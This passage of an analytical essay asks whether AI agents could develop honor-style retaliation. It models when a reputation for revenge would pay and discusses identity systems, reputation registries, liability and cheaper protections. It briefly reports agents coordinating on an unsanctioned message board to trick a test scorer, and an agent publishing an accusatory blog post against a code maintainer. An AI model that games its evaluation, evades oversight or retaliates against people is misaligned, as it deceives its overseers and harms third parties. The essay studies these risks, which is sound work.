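Changing a detail that affects the payoff but not the story can help show whether an agent is imitating or calculating. Teo's agents cooperated more when the prompt described a game without a fixed end, as we would expect from both imitation and calculation. But they kept contributing when told that they were in the final round, when contributing could no longer benefit them later. They seem to have responded to the kind of situation they were in rather than to the round they had reached. Larger models may behave differently. Teo cites a 2026 study by Affonso of 25 models in 38 games, in which cooperation collapsed in the last round.

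At first, the victims of retaliation would not notice whether an agent was calculating or playing an offended character. But a calculating agent should stop retaliating once it no longer gains from it, for example because someone else reliably punishes cheats, while an agent playing an offended character might continue until someone rewrites its prompt.

### An experiment that would isolate honor

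To isolate honor, an experiment has to make agents lose points when they retaliate and remove every benefit of retaliation except reputation. With the numbers from the cattle model, a thief would take 10 points from an agent, which could then give up 30 points to take 15 from the thief. The thief never returns, so conditional play is impossible. The researchers should decide in advance who steals, so that all agents face the same provocation. *From Apology to Action* (2026) fixes the outcomes of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in this way to study when agents apologize and offer compensation.

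The researchers would then vary three things independently, which gives eight conditions.

| What changes | If anger or fairness drives retaliation | If reputation drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Later opponents cannot learn how the agent responded | No change | Retaliation stops |
| The game ends after the agent's response | No change | Retaliation stops |
| A referee will reliably fine all later thieves | No change | Retaliation stops |

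The referee must arrive after the first theft, so that the first thief goes unpunished. If the referee had already punished the thief, an angry agent might hold back for that reason. The later opponents should be potential thieves who have nothing to offer as partners, because an agent might punish in front of potential partners to look trustworthy.

Good evidence of honor-like retaliation would be agents retaliating much more in the one condition with an audience, future interactions and no referee than in the other seven. Detecting a gap of 16 percentage points, like the one between public and private punishment, would take about 150 runs per condition, or about 1,200 runs in total for each model and wording. That is a small fraction of the number of decisions in the tournaments.

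A further experiment could test whether agents calculate when retaliation is worthwhile. If the game continues with a probability of 90 percent, the cattle model implies that at least five sixths of later opponents must hear of the retaliation. A calculating agent should therefore retaliate if all later opponents will hear of it and hold back if only half will. An agent that merely associates an audience with toughness would probably do the same in both cases. The prompts should avoid words such as "honor" and "revenge", and researchers should repeat the experiment with several wordings, with and without giving the agent a combative personality.

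A negative result would not rule out a code of honor. An agent that had absorbed one from human texts might retaliate in all eight conditions, which the experiment would classify as anger. The insulted southern students in Michigan likewise reacted angrily even though their reputation at home was not at stake.

No one appears to have published this experiment. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied how long the game was likely to last, and the study of third-party punishment varied the audience, but neither added a referee or let a victim give up some of its own payoff to warn off future thieves.

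## Whether weakly governed digital environments reward retaliation

Even an AI agent that calculated perfectly would retaliate for the sake of a reputation only where that reputation was useful. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, think it plausible that evolution made humans vengeful and that competition could do the same to AI systems. The comparison with herders breaks this idea into seven premises:

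1. Agents hold things worth taking.
2. No authority reliably stops others from taking them.
3. An agent keeps one identity long enough to earn a reputation.
4. Potential attackers can learn what it did before.
5. It can hurt an attacker.
6. Developers, training or users favor whatever dispositions succeed.
7. Nothing cheaper than retaliation protects the agent.

A Highland herder met most of these conditions because of where he lived. Whether software meets them depends on how people design the systems it runs on, so the conditions may hold in some digital markets but not others.

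### Something to take

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise them. In one example, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for payment in a currency made for agents, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. Savings make an assistant worth robbing, and money in a digital wallet is even easier to carry off than cattle. Software has been able to pay for data and computing power through a system called x402 since May 2025.

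Other digital property is less like a herd. Copying a dataset leaves the original in place, so the thief may gain 10 while the victim loses only 3. In the cattle model, this victim is like the farmer who loses a few sheaves, and should let the theft go if they would lose 30 by retaliating.

Agents also hold little so far. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of agents and their ratings. The registries run on blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep jointly. By mid-May 2026, the three largest registries listed about 173,000 agents, but only about 12,000 had a valid file naming a service that others could use.

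### Nobody to stop the thief

According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies AI systems by risk but does not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. Oversight can also fail inside an AI company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case in which agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents were trying to trick the program that scored their test, so the hack was not retaliation.

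People who use agents to commit theft or fraud are still breaking the law, even without special rules for agents. Many agents also work on platforms whose operators can act quickly. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that operators can suspend or exclude participants, keep records of past dealings and demand verified payment details.

Exclusion works like a fine equal to what the account is worth to its owner. In the cattle model, a fine of 40, imposed a quarter of the time, deterred a thief who stood to gain 10. A seller who could gain 10 by cheating therefore has reason to behave if his account will bring in 40 in future business and the platform catches one cheat in four. A seller who has just opened his account and can open another the same day loses nothing by being excluded, even if the platform catches every cheat.

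### Names that are easy to drop

Enforcement online is often weak because identities are disposable, which is a problem for the analogy with honor cultures. In a remote valley, the law is far away but everyone knows everyone else, so a victim who retaliates can earn a reputation for it. Where nobody can tell who is behind an account, thieves escape punishment and victims may not earn a reputation by retaliating.

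*The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how anyone who can easily get a new name can misbehave under the old one and leave the bad reputation behind. AI agents make this easier. Otsuka and colleagues note that people can copy a model and run many instances at once, and that agents often have no memory of earlier interactions. They also cite figures showing that fewer than a quarter of organizations give their agents separate identities. Many of the others let agents share access keys, so an outsider may be unable to tell which agent retaliated.

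Under the deterrence formula, retaliating is worthwhile if the loss k from doing so is at most δsL/(1 − δs), where δ is the weight on the next period, L is the loss from a theft and s is the share of potential attackers who know the agent's record. If δ = 0.9, L = 10 and half of potential attackers know the record, the agent gains 0.45 × 10/0.55, or about 8.2, from retaliating. It would lose 30 by retaliating, so it should let the theft go.

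The result is the same if all attackers check the record but the agent has only an even chance of keeping its identity from one period to the next. An agent that loses its identity also loses the reputation that was preventing thefts. When both problems occur, the two probabilities multiply. If an agent keeps its identity nine times in ten and nine in ten attackers check its record, s is 0.81 and one act of retaliation is worth about 27, which is still slightly too little.

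Disposable names also make it easier to escape a reputation for yielding. In a valley where most owners retaliate, thieves avoid strangers and rob men known to have let a theft pass. Such a man would have to move away to become a stranger again, while an agent only has to register under a new name. If many agents did this, a growing share of unknown agents would be ones that yield, and thieves would stop fearing strangers.

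But an agent with a fearsome reputation has reason to keep its name, and the technology for this exists. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) both describe agents that identify themselves with cryptographic keys. *Beyond the Sum* proposes that agents generate these keys themselves, and that reputation systems track their behavior even when each agent runs only briefly. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* favors globally unique identifiers that need no central provider, and adds that many other attributes only narrow down which group an agent belongs to. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considers it too early to tell whether identity systems for agents will work at scale.

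If they do work, they will strengthen reputations for retaliation as well as cooperation. Raising the share of attackers who recognize an agent from 50 to 90 percent increases the value of one act of retaliation from 8.2 to about 43, which is enough to make it worthwhile. Hammond and colleagues likewise call reputation "dual-use", but they suspect that building a reputation for carrying out self-damaging threats will often be a poor strategy, because the agent has to absorb the damage and then escape punishment itself.

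### A record that attackers can trust

Agents could spread news of a fight far faster than herders did, since one message can reach every other agent at once, but the news would be hard to verify.

Xiong and colleagues found that posting a rating in the ERC-8004 registries typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents, depending on the blockchain. They flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts (Sybils). When they removed these accounts' ratings, 16 percent of rated agents on one blockchain and 87 percent on another had no ratings left. Citing the same measurements, *AgentValve* (2026) reports that over 98 percent of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top rating could lift the typical rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

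At such prices an agent could buy a reputation for toughness without fighting. Attackers would soon learn to ignore even genuine reputations for toughness. The herder's reputation was believable partly because his neighbors could see his injuries.

Better designs can limit the fraud. *AgentValve* describes a trust network in which honest agents extend only limited trust to any part of the network, and adding fake accounts to that part can't increase the total trust it receives. This lets honest agents deal with partners they have some reason to trust. The design is less useful to an agent that wants to frighten strangers, because a thief doesn't need a chain of trust to his victim and may not follow one even if it exists.

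The registries also record how well an agent did its job, while an honor culture depends on knowing whether it retaliates. Clients rate agents with labels such as "uptime". The labels are free-form, so someone could add one for fighting back, but the thief knows most about the fight and has little reason to report it. Most agents would also have few fights to report. Gatta and colleagues distinguish how good a reputation is from how much evidence supports it, and assume that a good score attracts little business if there is little evidence for it. Attackers might likewise give little weight to an agent's having fought back once.

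### Means of striking back

An agent can retaliate by posting a bad rating, publishing an accusation, refusing service or trying to break into the attacker's systems. It may lose almost nothing by doing any of the first three, as with the blog post that an agent wrote about the maintainer who had rejected its code. This strengthens the case for retaliation. If k is 5 instead of 30, an agent that attackers recognize only half the time does better by retaliating, because 8.2 is more than 5.

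Retaliation must also do enough harm to deter the thief. A thief who gains 10 will stop only if he expects to lose at least that much. A bad rating can take no more from him than his online identity is worth, and a thief who plans ahead will use a worthless one. Breaking into his systems could do more damage, but the agent would first have to find them, and in many countries the break-in would be a crime even if the thief attacked first.

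Agents are also likely to retaliate against the wrong target, because an attacker who can invent an identity for a few cents may also be able to make it look like someone else's. As in the feud over the lost cow, one mistaken attack can lead to about twenty if both sides nearly always retaliate. Feuding families may take years to carry out that many attacks, but two agents could do it before either user noticed. Hammond and colleagues use the stock market crash of May 2010 to show how quickly automated systems can amplify one another. American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading programs that reacted to temporary imbalances contributed to the fall, although later studies concluded that they did not cause it.

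### Training, developers and the market

Even if a reputation for retaliating benefits an AI agent, retaliation will not spread by itself, because agents do not reproduce. Some process has to favor the agents that retaliate, and three processes could.

Training adjusts a model toward whatever earns it more reward, so the result depends on how developers define the reward. Suppose an agent can give up 5 points to lower a rival's score by 15 points. Revenge lowers the agent's reward by 5 if the reward is its own score, but raises it by 10 if the reward is its lead over the rival. Hammond and colleagues suggest that selection on relative performance could favor vengefulness for this reason. In this example, however, an unprovoked attack earns as much as revenge, and the agent gains even if nobody hears of it. Such training would therefore produce spite, which does not depend on reputation. Hammond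 and colleagues consider it an open question whether it does so in practice.

In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, each generation of agents could inherit the successful strategies of the one before. Under the same kind of selection, agents running on Claude kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, those running on GPT-4 started at about 70 percent and declined, and those running on Gemini were often below 60 percent. The experiment measured cooperation, so it doesn't show whether selection would have favored revenge.

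Developers select their agents' dispositions more deliberately than evolution does. A company that runs one model for millions of users has to consider conflicts between its own customers' agents, since retaliation would hurt both customers and they may blame the company. It also cares about lawsuits and bad publicity. A developer can therefore remove a disposition to retaliate even if it benefits each agent individually, which no herding society could do. This protection is weaker where users run modified copies of a freely available model.

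Users are more likely to want an agent that fights back, since thieves who avoid it will rob someone else's. The market could therefore favor more retaliation than is good for everybody. But if an agent goes a year without being robbed, its user can't tell whether it deterred thieves or none came, though he can see how much its fights cost him. Users who judge agents by their visible results may therefore undervalue deterrence.

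Agents could also become vengeful without any such selection, by imitating human writing, as Hammond and colleagues point out.

### Who pays for an agent's revenge

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that agents are not legal entities, so any penalty, such as a fine or jail term, must fall on a person or company. They suggest that an employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the company could all bear some responsibility. Where the law does not say how to divide that responsibility, each may hope that another will be penalized.

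Whether retaliation is worthwhile can depend on whether the operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, can be found. Suppose that, of the 30 units lost by retaliating, 5 are effort and expense and 25 are the average legal penalty. If the operator expects to bear all 30, retaliation is worthwhile only if at least 83 percent of attackers know the agent's record. If nobody can find the operator, he bears only the 5, and 37 percent is enough. It is realistic that an operator might not be found, since the one whose agent attacked the software maintainer came forward only anonymously.

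Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent to a legally responsible person or company. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only to a court or another authorized party. People usually take a better identity system to mean both that attackers recognize the agent and that a court can find its operator, but this arrangement could provide the second without the first. The table compares the possible combinations, assuming that either 90 percent of attackers recognize the agent or none do.

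| Identity system | Attackers recognize the agent | Court can find the operator | Value of retaliating | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable names | No | No | 0 | 5 |
| Lasting pseudonym | Yes | No | 43 | 5 |
| Lasting public name with a known operator | Yes | Yes | 43 | 30 |
| Disposable public name, operator's name held for courts | No | Yes | 0 | 30 |

Retaliation is most worthwhile under a lasting pseudonym, which an agent gets by generating its own key without registering an owner. With these numbers, retaliation is still worthwhile when operators are known, but only if the courts do nothing about theft. If courts can find thieves as easily as retaliators and fine one thief in four, nobody steals and a reputation for retaliating has no use.

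The system in the last row discourages retaliation, but it also keeps agents from building reputations for honest dealing, because their public names change. Their partners therefore depend entirely on the courts. Chan and colleagues also warn that identity binding can expose personal data and deter whistleblowers, even when only authorized parties can see the names.

### Cheaper ways to stay safe

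Herders had few alternatives to revenge, but AI agents and their users have several. They can restore lost data from a backup, for example, or have a stranger's payment held in escrow until the goods arrive.

| Protection | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Backups and reversals | Restore what the victim lost | Leaked secrets, money already spent |
| Escrow | Holds payment until the work is done | Theft outside the deal, dishonest evaluators |
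| Exclusion by other agents | Deprives a cheat of partners | Cheats who change names or need no partners |
| Platform sanctions | Suspend accounts, confiscate deposits | Attackers outside the platform |
| Verifiable commitments | Show in advance what an agent will do | Errors, unpredictable agents, threats used for extortion |

Backups reduce the victim's loss, L. Chan and colleagues discuss rollbacks, which cancel or undo an agent's actions. If a rollback restores seven tenths of a loss, L falls from 10 to 3, and the victim does better to accept the remaining loss than to lose 30 by retaliating.

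Escrow prevents a cheat from running off with the payment. Gatta and colleagues describe a proposed blockchain standard, ERC-8183, under which the client puts the payment in escrow, the provider does the work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or return it. This works only if the evaluator is honest.

A provider can also put down a deposit that it loses if it cheats. Gatta and colleagues use their model to calculate how large the deposit must be. Suppose an agent handles 100 of its clients' money, earns 5 in fees for honest work, and could steal 50. Starting again under a new name would cost it 5. Without a deposit, cheating brings in 45 now and honesty 5. With a deposit of 40, both bring in 5. This example ignores the cost of good service and the interest lost on the deposit, which make honesty less attractive, and future business, which makes it more attractive. In their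 model, a good reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because clients entrust more money to an agent that has one. With 200 in its care and no deposit, the same agent could gain 95 by cheating and only 10 by being honest.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that exclusion can require less sacrifice than revenge, using language-model agents told to pursue their own interests. In their basic game, one agent can give up c to give another a larger benefit b, and the same two never meet again. The recipient then sends everyone a message about what the donor did, in one of five tones. Cooperation can last if δ, the weight agents give to future payoffs, is at least c/b, so with b = 3 and c = 1, even fairly impatient agents have reason to help. Without gossip, GPT-4o mini helped 36 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 percent, and two other models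 never. Gossip increased cooperation, and the agents learned to shun persistent cheats even when some gossipers colluded.

A cheat who has been shunned may return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick describe a remedy in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have earned a good reputation. If a cheat can gain 10 from his first betrayal, he must lose at least 10 through this treatment. Honest newcomers have to accept it too, so Friedman and Resnick see some loss to society as unavoidable when people can easily change names.

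Verifiable commitments can replace a reputation. Hammond and colleagues note that agents consist of code, which other agents could in theory read. An agent could then show a potential partner that it will keep its side of a deal, or show a thief that it will retaliate, even if it has never retaliated before. Like a man with a temper, it would retaliate after a theft without weighing whether doing so was worthwhile. In the cattle model, if more than 75 percent of attackers read its code and believe it, such an agent does better than one that yields. A digital market could thus reward credible threats of retaliation even where it does not reward a history of carrying them out.

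Such threats are dangerous because they also work for extortion, and because a false alarm can trigger them with no human able to stop them. Hammond and colleagues compare them to the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. They add that agents' ability to read one another's code has not yet been put to practical use. Language models make this harder because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can respond differently to the same input. A threat would be easier to believe if it came from a simple program that destroys a deposit under fixed conditions.

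These protections are least effective against a thief who has no account worth losing and needs no partners. But he is also the hardest to retaliate against, because the victim can't find him and he has no reputation to damage. Retaliation is more likely to be worthwhile between parties who depend on their reputations and can't go to court, such as established sellers in an illegal online market. These sellers have lasting pseudonyms, wealth that others can steal, and customers who talk to each other. If they let AI agents run their businesses, those agents would be in much the same position as the herder.
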